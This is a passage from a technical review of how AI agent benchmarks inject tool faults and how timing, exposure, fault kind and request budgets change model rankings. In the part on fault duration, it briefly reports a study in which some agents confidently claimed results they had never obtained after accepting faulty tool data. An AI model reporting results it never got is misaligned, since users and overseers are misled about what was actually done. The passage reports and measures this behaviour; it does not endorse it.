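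The ranking depends on *q*:

| Share of faults that strike early | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |
| 40% | 0.66 | 0.66 | Tie |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.675 | B |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |

Every row compares the same two models. A benchmark that always injects the fault early will rank A first, and one that always injects it late will rank B first. Randomising the timing averages the two results, but somebody still has to choose the weights. If half the faults come early, A wins by 5 points, and if only a quarter do, B wins by 7.5.

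The designer may make this choice without realising it. For example, DynaWeave's random activation favours the early breaks between actions. With a probability of 0.2 at each of ten breaks, about 75 percent of the events that occur fall in the first half of the run. With that share, A would beat B by about 80 percent to 62 percent.

If every call is equally likely to fail, the stages of a task that take more calls will tend to get more faults. When an agent spends eight of its ten calls searching, 80 percent of the faults will hit searches on average. An injector that instead picks a random second of the run will mostly hit the slowest stages. Both methods are random, and neither is more neutral than the other.

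The results for scientific agents may include such a reversal. When units or scales changed early in a task, GPT-5.6 lost 7.3 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 3.3. When they changed late, GPT-5.6 lost 5.4 points and DeepSeek lost 9.6. Averaged over an even mix of early and late faults, the losses are almost equal, at 6.3 and 6.5 points. These losses are relative to each model's own clean runs, and Lyu and colleagues report no margins of error for them, so the reversal could be partly noise. Still, they show that crossing results like those of A and B are plausible for real models.

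A benchmark meant to predict performance in use should inject faults when real ones would occur. MerchantBench goes some way towards this by calibrating its supplier events to records from a wholesale platform. Few designers have such records, and the right timing for a travel agency may be wrong for a hospital. Designers can deal with this by publishing separate scores for early and late faults. Anyone who knows what share of their own systems' faults come early can then weight the two scores to match and calculate which model suits them better.

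### Aiming at a critical moment

Sometimes a tester wants to know what happens when a failure occurs at one particular moment. Jarmak describes a program that asks a code-hosting service to merge a change into a project. The service merges the change, but the program crashes before recording this. Its replacement finds the step recorded as started but not finished, and sends the request again. The timed-out payment in the Lisbon booking has a similar gap between the charge and its confirmation. According to Jarmak, this gap remains even when both systems are reliable, because one system acts and the other has to record the action afterwards.

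Random faults seldom land in such a gap. Suppose a task takes 60 calls, one of which is a payment, and each run contains one fault at a random position. The fault then hits the payment in one run out of 60 on average. A test of 200 runs would produce about three such hits on average, with a 3 percent chance of none. Observing 100 failed payments per model would take about 6,000 runs per model, compared with 100 if the injector attached the fault to the payment.

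Deciding at random, separately for each call, whether to inject a fault is of limited help, because when the agent fails the task, any of several faults could be responsible. With a probability of 0.1 per call, the payment fails in one run out of ten, but the other 59 calls contain about six faults on average. Only about one run in 5,000 would contain a failed payment and no other fault.

The chances are lower still if the fault has to fall between the payment and its confirmation. If that interval lasts half a second in a five-minute run, a crash at a random instant hits it once in 600 runs on average. The tests that Jarmak recommends deliberately stop the program in such intervals. They use five stopping points, ranging from before the work starts to after the result is safely stored, and one of them is the gap between an action and its record. Xu's trials also targeted this gap.

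Targeting faults at critical moments has its own drawbacks. The designer must know in advance which moments are critical, and will miss any they did not think of. Developers can also easily see which moments to tune their agents for. And a score from targeted faults is a poor measure of overall reliability, because it gives a rare event far more weight than it has in ordinary use.

A benchmark can reasonably include both kinds of test. Random faults show how an agent copes across a whole task and can expose unexpected weaknesses, while targeted faults provide enough cases to judge a rare but serious mistake. The designer should publish the two scores separately. In a combined score, the number of targeted runs becomes another hidden weight that can decide which model comes first, like the share of early faults in the example of A and B.

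## Does the same failure rate give every model the same number of failures?

No, because the rate applies to each tool call, and models differ in how many calls they make. A model that takes more calls to finish a task will usually encounter more faults. Some planned faults also never occur, and software can clear others before the model sees them. Whether this makes a comparison unfair depends on what the tester wants to find out.

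### More calls bring more faults

Suppose two agents attempt the same task, and each tool call independently fails with probability 0.1. One agent finishes in 5 calls and the other in 30. The first encounters 0.5 failures on average and has a 59 percent chance of encountering none. The second encounters 3 on average and has only a 4 percent chance of encountering none. The failure rate is the same for both, but the second agent encounters six times as many failures on average.

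This treats the number of calls as fixed. In practice it varies, and a fault can change it by making the agent retry or give up. The average number of faults still follows a simple rule, known as Wald's identity:

$$E[F] = p \, E[N]$$

where *F* is the number of faults in a run, *N* is the number of calls, and *E* means the average over many runs. The rule holds because the agent decides whether to make its *k*th call without knowing whether that call will fail. The chance that the agent makes the call and it fails is therefore *p* times the chance that the agent makes the call. Adding up these chances over all the calls gives the identity.

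The identity requires every call to have the same probability of failing, whatever happened earlier in the run. The agent must also decide whether to continue without any information about future draws, and the average number of calls must be finite, which a cap on calls guarantees. The identity does not apply to faults that last for several calls, because a call just after a fault is then more likely to fail. It also does not apply if an analyst looks only at successful runs. If an agent gives up whenever a call fails, for example, its successful runs contain no faults, however many calls they took.

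An agent's reaction to its first fault affects how many more it encounters. Suppose a task needs five successful calls and *p* is still 0.1. An agent that retries every failed call until it succeeds makes 5.56 calls on average and encounters 0.56 faults. An agent that gives up at the first fault averages 4.10 calls and 0.41 faults. Both have a 59 percent chance of encountering no faults, because they behave identically until a call fails.

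The chance that a run has no fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of calls the agent would make if nothing failed. When *n* varies between runs, the correct method is to calculate the chance for each run length and then average the results. Putting the average *n* into the formula gives the wrong answer. For example, suppose *p* is 0.1, half of the runs need 5 calls and half need 30. The average is 17.5 calls, for which the formula gives a 16 percent chance of no fault. The true figure is 32 percent, the average of 59 percent for the short runs and 4 percent for the long ones.

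Planning a fixed number of faults does not solve the problem, because an agent that finishes early misses the later ones. If the injector places *K* faults at random among the first *N* calls, an agent that stops after *m* calls has this chance of meeting none:

$$\binom{N-m}{K} \bigg/ \binom{N}{K}$$

The table compares three faults placed among 30 calls with independent draws at *p* = 0.1:

| Calls in the run | Average faults, either schedule | No fault, independent draws | No fault, three faults in 30 positions |
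|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 59% | 57% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 21% | 11% |
| 30 | 3 | 4% | 0% |

The average number of failures is the same under both schedules, and the five-call agent is almost equally likely to avoid failures altogether under either one. Fixing the number of failures exposes agents equally only if they all reach the last position where a failure is injected.

### An experiment with three scaffolds

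Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, logged every fault they injected, so their experiment shows how much exposure to faults can vary in practice. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Their injector, MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and the tools and can corrupt, delay or withhold a tool's response, or replace it with an error message. It draws these faults from a mix based on problem reports from public MCP projects.

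The experiment used 25 tasks and two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each model ran in three scaffolds: the planning loop from the MCP-Bench benchmark, OpenAI's Agents SDK, and LangChain. Every combination of task, model and scaffold ran without the injector, with the injector passing all responses through unchanged, and with the injector adding faults. With three seeds per condition, this made 1,350 runs, or "cells".

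In their main comparison, Iannillo and colleagues paired each faulted run with a clean run that had the same task, seed, model and scaffold. The injector was present in the clean run but changed nothing. They had GPT-4o mini judge each completed run five times on several ten-point scales and took the median. In the main analysis, a run that timed out or crashed under faults scored zero.

The average score for task completion fell 60 percent, from 8.08 to 3.23. Across the six combinations of model and scaffold, 88 to 97 percent of faulted runs still ended normally, compared with 95 to 100 percent of clean runs. Among pairs in which both runs ended normally, the score fell 57 percent, so most of the loss came from worse answers rather than from crashes or timeouts.

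The larger model showed no sign of being more resilient. Iannillo and colleagues estimated that its retention differed from the smaller model's by −0.009, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Scores overall fell to about 40 percent of their clean level, so an interval this wide allows for a large difference in either direction. The larger model completed 91.1 percent of its faulted runs and the smaller one 95.6 percent, but about half of that gap was also present in the clean runs. Among completed faulted runs, the larger model's answers scored slightly higher, at 3.68 against 3.26.

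The scaffolds differed in how far scores fell, how many faults each run met, and what the agent did after a fault:

| Scaffold | Fall in score (points) | Faults per run | Switched to another tool | Retried the same tool | Stopped calling tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench loop | 5.19 | 8.6 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 5.10 | 1.8 | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| LangChain | 4.26 | 2.3 | 33% | 24% | 44% |

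LangChain lost the least, but the evidence for its advantage is weak. The confidence interval for its lead over the MCP-Bench loop is 0.01 to 1.86 points, and the interval for its lead over the OpenAI scaffold includes zero. Iannillo and colleagues did not correct these tests for multiple comparisons, and they call the result suggestive.

All three scaffolds used the same fault settings, but runs in the MCP-Bench loop encountered nearly five times as many faults as runs in the OpenAI scaffold. The loop also made more than four times as many tool calls. The larger model also encountered more faults than the smaller one, averaging 4.6 per run against 3.9. Iannillo and colleagues list this as one possible reason the larger model completed fewer runs.

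Wald's identity does not apply to this injector, because most of its faults are permanent. The injector draws a fault at the first tool call of a run. If the fault is permanent, as it is 91 percent of the time, every later call to any tool also fails. After the same single draw, one run can therefore record 2 faults and another 20, because the second agent kept calling tools for longer.

Among completed runs with at least one fault, each additional fault was associated with a score 0.06 points higher (95 percent confidence interval −0.004 to 0.12). The extra faults probably did not improve the scores. Most of the damage came with the first fault, since a permanent fault affects everything after it. Agents that kept calling tools after that recorded more faults but also had more chances to put together a partial answer. For example, runs in which the tools returned plausible but wrong data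 averaged 7.5 faults, compared with 4.2 for runs in which the tools returned permanent error messages.

The number of faults and the number of calls are therefore confounded, so this experiment cannot show how much harm each additional fault does. It also cannot fully separate how well a scaffold handles faults from how many it encounters. But the number of faults alone is a poor explanation for the differences between scaffolds, because the OpenAI scaffold encountered the fewest and lost almost as many points as the MCP-Bench loop, which encountered the most.

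At the other extreme, 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition, or 12 percent, had no faults. In 29 of them, the agent never called a tool. In the other 26, the injector drew an intermittent fault that never occurred. Such a fault has at most a 10 percent chance of affecting any given call, and the agent made two calls or fewer in half of the fault-condition runs.

### Faults that wait for a particular call

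A fault tied to one tool never occurs if the agent doesn't use that tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected one fault per run into 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. In each task, a user gives an agent several instructions in turn. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which deliberates before it answers, and a standard model from the same family.

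To set the timing, Kraishan halved the number of instructions in the conversation to get a step number, counting each tool call as one step. The fault then struck the first eligible call from that step onwards. This tended to place faults early: the median fault came at step 3, whereas the reference solutions had a median of 7 calls. A timeout or a corrupted value could strike any tool. The other two faults made a tool disappear or renamed one of its inputs, and they waited for the agent to call a tool that Kraishan had chosen from the reference solution. Each type of fault had 384 runs:

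| Fault | Runs in which it occurred | Median step at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 99% | 2 |
| Corrupted value | 97% | 2 |
| Missing tool | 71% | 5 |
| Renamed input | 74% | 5 |

Kraishan excluded the runs in which the fault never occurred, leaving 1,694 of 1,920 runs, including 384 clean ones. The four fault types were therefore tested at different moments and on differently selected runs. For example, a missing tool affected only agents that had followed the expected route far enough to need it.

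Agents treated the tool's response as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs with an explicit error, but in 58.8 percent of runs with a corrupted value. (They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of clean runs.) Two of the three types of explicit error usually came later than the corrupted values, so timing could explain part of the gap. Comparing only timeouts with corrupted values would be fairer, since both occurred in nearly every run and at about the same step.

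To measure recovery, Kraishan checked whether a faulted run left the simulated system in the same state as a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs agreed 63.3 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 39.9 percent after a missing tool but stayed within normal variation for the other three faults. Late timing alone is unlikely to explain this drop, because renamed inputs occurred at the same median step and in a similar share of runs. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their standard counterparts and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally well.

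A fault is more likely to occur if it depends on something almost every agent does. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (Jia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of arranging the software around a model, using 200 tasks from the same leaderboard. Each task had one scheduled fault, which would shut down the tool process at the first tool call of the second round of conversation. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the fault occurred in 197 of the 200 tasks under each arrangement. With mimo-v2.5-pro, the number differed between arrangements, even though the tasks and the schedule were the same.

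Even with 197 shutdowns in each setup, the number of failed calls differed. When the tools ran as separate processes connected through MCP, agents made 1,212 calls to tools that were no longer running, about six per shutdown. When everything ran in a single process, they made 189. Under Logos, the setup Jia and colleagues designed, they made none, because the software announced that the tool was gone.

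The single-process arrangement also lost all 197 affected sessions, whereas the other two lost none. That result depends partly on the test's rule against resending an instruction after a restart. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that without this rule, no arrangement would have lost a session. They report results for all 200 tasks separately from results for the tasks in which the fault occurred.

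### Faults that the model never sees

Software can also clear a fault before the model learns about it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models with a fault probability of 20 percent per call. When a call fails, their protocol allows up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Out of 100 calls, the average number still failing at each stage is:

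| Stage | Calls still failing |
|---|---|
| The injector draws a fault | 20 |
| After the first retry | 14 |
| After the second retry | 7 |
| After the third retry | 2.1 |

The probability that a call still fails at the end is:

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

Whether a fault reaches the model depends on whether the agent or the tool wrapper makes the retries, and the paper is inconsistent on this. In its description, the agent may retry the operation. In its pseudocode, the function that wraps each tool makes the retries and returns nothing to the agent until one works or all three have failed. If the injector follows the pseudocode, only 2.1 percent of calls return a visible fault. The rest return a normal response after an extra delay of at most 0.3 seconds.

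If the agent instead received every error and always used its three retries, it would see 20 failures on the first attempts and then 14, 7 and 2.1 on the retries, or about 43 error messages per 100 operations. The same nominal rate of 20 percent could therefore produce either about 2 or about 43 visible failures per 100 operations.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most of the models kept nearly all of their accuracy when faults were injected, and concluded that models handle technical failures gracefully. But under the pseudocode, 81 percent of ten-call runs would contain no visible fault, compared with 11 percent if every injected fault reached the agent. High accuracy would then be weak evidence of good recovery, because most agents would have had few faults to recover from.

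A change can also take full effect without the model receiving any sign of it. In Kadu, Gopal and colleagues' *EnvOS* (2026), an agent uses simulated office software that changes a record partway through the task, but only after sending the agent the old value. If the record changed earlier, the agent would read the new value and have no outdated information. Kadu and colleagues also log whether the software sent a page and whether the page reached the model, but they warn that neither proves the model understood it.

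In one of their tasks, the location of a clinic appointment changes before the agent confirms a booking. The change occurred in every version, but the confirmation page differed. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 runs when the page added no information, in 2 of 16 when it had a reminder and a link to the original record, and in 15 of 16 when it displayed the current location. Success in this task depended almost entirely on what the model saw after the change, so counting changes alone would hide the main difference between the versions. The same model did not need this help in an insurance task, where it checked the policy again on its own and succeeded in all ten runs.

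### Equal hazard or equal exposure?

A benchmark can give every model the same risk of a fault at each call (*equal hazard*) or the same faults in each run (*equal exposure*). Both are reasonable, but they measure different things and can rank the same two agents differently.

Equal hazard suits a company that wants to know how often an agent will finish its work using unreliable tools. If each call to the airline has a 10 percent chance of failing, an agent that books a trip in 5 calls is less likely to hit a failure than one that needs 30. It will complete more bookings even if it is no better at recovering, so its score should reflect the advantage of needing fewer calls.

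If a developer wants to know how well a model recovers from faults, the test should give each model the same number and kinds of faults at comparable points in the task. Otherwise, a model that recovers poorly may score well because it encountered few faults.

Suppose that a quick agent needs 5 calls and recovers from 80 percent of faults, while a thorough agent needs 30 calls and recovers from 95 percent. Both always succeed in clean runs, and either fails the task if it does not recover from a fault. If the draws are independent and we ignore the extra calls needed for recovery, an agent's chance of success is:

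$$S = [1 - p(1-r)]^n$$

where *r* is the chance of recovering from a fault and *n* is the number of calls. With *p* = 0.1, the two aims give these success rates:

| Test | Quick agent | Thorough agent | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hazard: 10% chance of a fault at each call | 90% | 86% | Quick |
| Equal exposure: one fault in every run | 80% | 95% | Thorough |

The quick agent wins the first test because it encounters 0.5 faults per run on average, while the thorough agent encounters 3. The thorough agent wins the second test because both agents encounter exactly one. Both rankings are valid, but a leaderboard without a stated aim could lead a reader to choose the wrong agent.

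However, making fewer calls is not always better. In the Lisbon booking, the last of the six calls fetches the itinerary to check it. An agent that skips this check is less likely to encounter a fault, but it will miss any mistakes the check would have caught. Equal hazard therefore favours the agent that skips the check, and only a good test of the final result can penalise it for the omission.

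Equal exposure also has a drawback, because it gives agents that make fewer calls a higher failure rate. With one fault per run, the quick agent loses one call in 5 and the thorough agent one in 30, a sixfold difference. Few real services behave this way, so the score measures recovery but does not predict how often the agent would succeed in use.

A tester can serve both aims by recording the number of calls and the outcome of each fault. The tester can then estimate *n* and *r* from these records and use the formula to get a rough success rate for any *p*. The formula works only if recovery from a fault doesn't depend on when the fault occurs or how many came before it. The results from scientific agents suggest that recovery often depends on both, so testing directly at the expected failure rate is safer.

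### Can testers drop the runs without faults?

Dropping the runs without a fault and comparing the rest is a problem because agents help determine which runs have faults. Each model is left with a different selection of tasks, even if all the models started with the same ones.

Suppose that half of the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard. Model A makes 5 calls on easy tasks and model B makes 15, while both make 30 on hard tasks. Once they have met at least one fault, both models complete 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones, so they recover equally well. With a fault probability of 0.1 per call, dropping the zero-exposure runs has this effect:

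| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy runs with at least one fault | 41% | 79% |
| Hard runs with at least one fault | 96% | 96% |
| Share of easy tasks among the remaining runs | 30% | 45% |
| Success rate in the remaining runs | 62% | 68% |

Model B scores 6 points higher on recovery only because it took longer on the easy tasks, so more of them stayed in its average. Comparing the models on easy and hard tasks separately would remove the difference in this example, but it would not always be enough. Even on a single task, the runs with no injected fault tend to be those where the agent found a short route.

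In the MCP-Injector experiment, dropping the 55 zero-exposure runs raises the measured fall in score from 60 to 67 percent. The higher figure is not simply more accurate, because the zero-exposure runs differed from the others before any fault occurred. Their paired clean runs scored 7.61, compared with 8.15 for the others. In 26 of the zero-exposure runs, an intermittent fault never took effect, largely by chance, while in the other 29 there was no fault because the agent never called a tool.

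In one of those 29 runs, gpt-oss-120B converted units from memory without using the conversion tool. The judge gave it 9.3 out of 10 for completing the task and 1.2 for using tools appropriately. Avoiding a broken tool did no harm if the user only wanted a correct conversion, but an answer from memory could have been badly wrong if the task had been to find today's ticket price. Dropping such runs hides this behaviour whether or not it does harm.

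Medical trials face a similar problem when some patients never take the drug, and researchers usually start by comparing all patients by the group they were assigned to. A benchmark can do the same by scoring every run under its assigned schedule, whether or not a fault occurred. This compares models at the same failure rate without selection bias. The tester can then separately publish the results for runs that had a fault, along with the share of each model's runs that had one.

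### Attaching the fault to the agent's choice

A better way to equalize exposure is to make sure every model encounters the fault. Zhu, Ma and colleagues built the ToolMaze benchmark (*When Tools Fail*, 2026) partly because they thought random placement made it hard to compare how efficiently agents recover. They map the valid routes through each task in advance, including groups of interchangeable tools, and attach the fault to a group instead of a single tool.

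If an agent could buy its Lisbon ticket through either of two booking services, ToolMaze would inject the fault into whichever one the agent called first and leave the other alone. An agent therefore can't avoid the fault by happening to choose a particular service. A temporary fault affects only that first call, while a permanent one disables the service for the rest of the run. The most complex tasks have several branches, and each branch can have one such fault. The faulty response is fixed in advance, so every model receives the same one.

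Injecting the fault into whichever tool the agent chooses removes both luck and skill from the choice. An agent gains nothing by picking the more reliable of two services. That is acceptable in a test of recovery, but would be misleading in a test of how often an agent succeeds with real services.

An agent can still miss the fault by failing before it reaches the group. Zhu and colleagues calculate their recovery rate only from runs in which the agent met the fault, so the rate can leave out more of the hard tasks for a model that often fails early. Their measure of recovery cost includes the runs that never met the fault and counts them as 0, the same as a perfectly efficient recovery, while a failed recovery counts as 1. If one model meets the fault in every run with an average cost of 0.4, and another meets it in only half of its runs with an average cost of 0.7 in those runs, the second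 gets the better score, 0.35 against 0.4. Averaging over only the runs that met the fault would put the first model ahead, but each average would then cover a different set of runs.

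## Does the same number of failures do the same harm?

Even when a benchmark equalises exposure, so that every model meets exactly three faults in every run, some runs can be much harder than others. In the Lisbon booking, three timeouts that each clear on the next attempt add three calls, while a single wrong price that looks normal can lead the agent to buy the wrong ticket. The harm depends on the kind of fault, how long it lasts, whether the agent gets any warning, how close together the faults are and how many spare calls the task allows.

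### Some kinds of fault do far more damage

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of disturbance on the same 149 tasks, written for ten purpose-built websites that included a shop, a calendar and an email service. Eight models, all since superseded, attempted the tasks on the clean sites and under each disturbance, with a limit of 100 steps per run. Scripts checked whether the agent had reached checkpoints such as opening the right page or filling in a form correctly. The scores are the share of checkpoints passed, not the share of tasks completed. Graduate students in computer science also did the tasks and passed every checkpoint in every condition.

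| Disturbance | What changes | Checkpoints passed (model average) | Steps taken by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 54.3% | 7.0 |
| Noise | The page's code contains decoys and broken-up text | 49.8% | 7.0 |
| Failure | Actions fail at random, with probability 0.35 | 46.1% | 10.3 |
| Chaos | Text and buttons change size, tilt or move | 45.8% | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 9.7 |
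| Remapped controls, announced | Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% | 7.8 |
| Remapped controls, unannounced | Some buttons need a double click, and the page does not say so | 26.2% | 7.7 |

Retention was about 92 percent under noise and 48 percent under unannounced remapping, but these conditions do not contain equal numbers of faults. Bai and colleagues set each disturbance to what they considered a moderate level. A remapped button affects every attempt to use it, while random failures affect about one action in three. The table shows that "moderate" disturbances can do very different amounts of harm, but we can't use it to compare the harm from one remapped click with the harm from one failed click.

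The two disturbances also call for different responses, because repeating an action will probably work after a random failure, but repeating a single click on a remapped button never will. Agents performed the same action at least twice in a row in 83 percent of runs with random failures and in 96 percent of runs with unannounced remapping. In one run with unannounced remapping, an agent performed the same action 92 times in a row.

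*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classifies tool errors by the response they require. After a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call if doing so is safe. If a required field is empty, the agent should correct the call. If it lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. An agent that always retries would score well on a benchmark full of dropped connections and badly on one full of permission errors, even if both had the same number of errors.

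How failures rank by severity can also depend on the measure. In Kraishan's experiment, a missing tool reduced recovery the most, but a renamed input added more steps, with an average of 1.85 compared with 1.47 for a missing tool. A corrupted value added only 0.56. However, the recovery measure covered only the final state of the system, so an agent that told the user a wrong balance could still count as having recovered.

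### How long it lasts, and whether the agent gets a warning

ToolMaze separates the duration of a fault from its visibility. Zhu and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks with all four combinations of brief or lasting faults and error messages or silently wrong data. They also repeated the tests with a prompt that alerted the agent to possible failures. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of their models completed:

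| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude, alerted | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Error message, first call only | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Error message, every call | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Wrong data, first call only | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Wrong data, every call | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

Without the alert, a lasting error message did much more damage than a brief one, but wrong data did about the same damage whether it was brief or lasting. This is probably because an agent that trusts the wrong data has no reason to call the tool again, so it never benefits from the tool's recovery. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes the same mechanism. In that study, 6 to 26 percent of faulted runs ended with the agent confidently reporting a result it had never obtained, and the problem began when the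 agent accepted faulty data the first time it received it.

The effect of duration on error messages depends partly on what counts as success. A quarter of the ToolMaze tasks have no alternative tool, so if the fault is permanent, the agent must recognise this and stop gracefully to succeed. In those tasks, a permanent fault changes what the agent has to do, as well as lasting longer.

A small change in how long a failure lasts can also matter. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reused ToolMaze's injector but changed one line so that a tool returned wrong data on its first two calls instead of only the first. An agent that checks a suspicious value by calling the tool again would get the right value with the original injector but wrong data again with the altered one.

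A warning also helps some models more than others. In StressWeb, announcing the remapped controls raised the average score by 5 points, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 10 points and GLM-4.6V gained 0.3.

The position of an error message in the conversation can change what the agent does next. Woo and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on temporary errors that appeared only in the tool's response. Five of the six repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases, although that was the right move. They then added a message in the user's turn that restated the error and advised the model what to do. This raised success on ToolMaze tasks with error messages by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. Some of that gain may come from the advice rather than the message's position.

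### Faults that come together

Suppose a scaffold tries each of the six calls in the Lisbon booking up to three times, and every run contains three one-call timeouts somewhere in the first eight attempts. The booking fails only if all three timeouts come in a row, because they then use up every attempt at one call. When the injector picks the positions at random, this happens in 6 of the 56 possible arrangements, so about 11 percent of bookings fail. If the three failures came instead from a single outage lasting three calls, every booking would fail.

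Over a whole benchmark, clustering failures can instead reduce the harm. If one wrong value is enough to ruin a run, three wrong values in the same run ruin only one booking, whereas spreading them over three runs ruins three. The results for scientific agents fit this pattern, since a second or third fault of the same type usually added much less harm than the first.

### Two schedules with the same average

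A budget can also fix the average intensity of the faults but let it vary during the run. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads several pages of trade records from a simulated service, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the cleaned data. The service injects faults such as refused requests and duplicated rows, and a seed fixes both the records and the random draws.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* to test whether escalating faults do more harm than constant faults with the same average intensity. They pre-registered the test, writing down the hypothesis, method and success criterion before they collected the data.

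The task had 75 records on five pages. The injector used an intensity between 0 and 1 to set the chances of a refused request and of duplicated rows. Under the escalating schedule, intensity rose from 0 to 1 as the agent made progress, so an agent could not avoid the later faults by working faster. Under the constant schedule, intensity stayed at 0.60, which Zhang and colleagues give as the average of the escalating schedule.

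In both schedules, the service also mixed summary rows into the data above a threshold of 0.70. Only the escalating schedule crossed that threshold, late in the run, which is why Zhang and colleagues expected the two schedules to diverge. But this also meant that the schedules contained different kinds of fault, so a clear result would not have isolated the effect of escalation.

Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each completed 20 runs under each schedule, with the same seeds for both. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the *escalation penalty* is the average score under constant faults minus the average under escalating faults. Confirming the hypothesis required at least one frontier reasoning model to have a penalty with a 95 percent confidence interval entirely above zero and a p-value below 0.05.

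In the first experiment, the penalty was 0.000 for all three models, with a confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.007. However, Zhang and colleagues disclosed that the experiment had departed from their plan in a way that made an effect almost impossible to detect. The scaffold left the model to decide only whether to retry a refused request or skip the page. The score was the share of true records fetched, which ignores duplicates and summary rows, so neither could lower it. Retries did not count against the agent, so refused requests did no harm to an agent that kept trying. A model could affect its score only by skipping a page, and no model did so in any of the 120 runs.

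They then repeated the test as planned. This time the model did all the work itself, and the benchmark's deployed scorer graded the result:

| Model | Escalation penalty | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.005 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.167 |

The confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 0.002 to 0.023, so the result met the criterion and technically confirmed the hypothesis. But the deployed scorer grades the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work. It doesn't compare the submitted values with the true records. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same GPT-5 runs against those records, the penalty was practically zero, because GPT-5 had submitted equally correct data under both schedules. The effect under the deployed scorer was also small, and with three models tested, a p-value of 0.034 would not be significant after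 a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that escalation made the data worse, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, 20 runs per schedule almost always detected a penalty of about 0.2 but could miss one of about 0.06.

### When each retry uses up a request

In an exploratory follow-up, Zhang and colleagues limited each run to eight requests for the five pages, and every retry counted towards the limit. Under the escalating schedule, but not the constant one, the service also cut the limit by three partway through the run.

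Now all three models had a penalty in the share of true records they fetched: 0.087 for Llama, 0.063 for GPT-5 and 0.046 for Claude. The penalties for Llama and GPT-5 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but Claude's did not. The models also began skipping pages, 38 times in 120 runs.

The test itself must produce most of the effect. To check whether the models cope badly with escalating failures, Zhang and colleagues ran the same test with a fixed rule that always retries and uses no language model. Its penalty was 0.096, larger than any model's. Bad judgement under stress can't explain that penalty, because the rule responds to every failure in the same way.

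The cause is simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent needs *n* pages, may make *Q* requests, and retries whenever the service refuses one. If *f* requests fail, the number of pages it misses is:

$$\max(0,\; f - (Q - n))$$

where *Q* − *n* is the number of spare requests. Under the constant schedule, the agent has 8 − 5 = 3 spare requests, so two refusals cost it nothing. After the cut, the escalating schedule allows five requests in total for five pages. With none to spare, two refusals cost it two pages.

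Skipping a failed page doesn't help at that point. If the service refuses the request for page 3, an agent that retries gets page 3 but has no request left for page 5, while an agent that skips page 3 can still fetch page 5. Both end up with four pages. The results support this. Under the escalating schedule, Llama and GPT-5 fetched the same share of records on all 20 seeds, and Claude differed from them on only one.

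The models' penalties differed mainly because the models behaved differently under the constant schedule, which left them with spare requests. Under that schedule, Claude skipped seven times and fetched 77.4 percent of the records, while Llama skipped once and fetched 82.3 percent. Claude's penalty was smaller because it did worse in this easier condition, not because it handled the harder one better. A rule that always skips had no significant penalty, but it fetched only about 70 percent of the records under either schedule.

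Zhang and colleagues also varied the limit. The penalty shrank as the number of spare requests grew:

| Request limit | Spare requests after the cut | Llama | GPT-5 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

With no spare requests, it makes no difference whether the agent retries or skips, and four are enough to cover almost any mistake. The test can therefore distinguish good decisions from bad ones only between those levels. With two spare requests, for example, Claude never ran out because it tended to skip, though the differences between models there were too small to be conclusive. The follow-up also can't show whether escalating faults do more harm than constant ones under the same limit, because only the escalating schedule included the cut.

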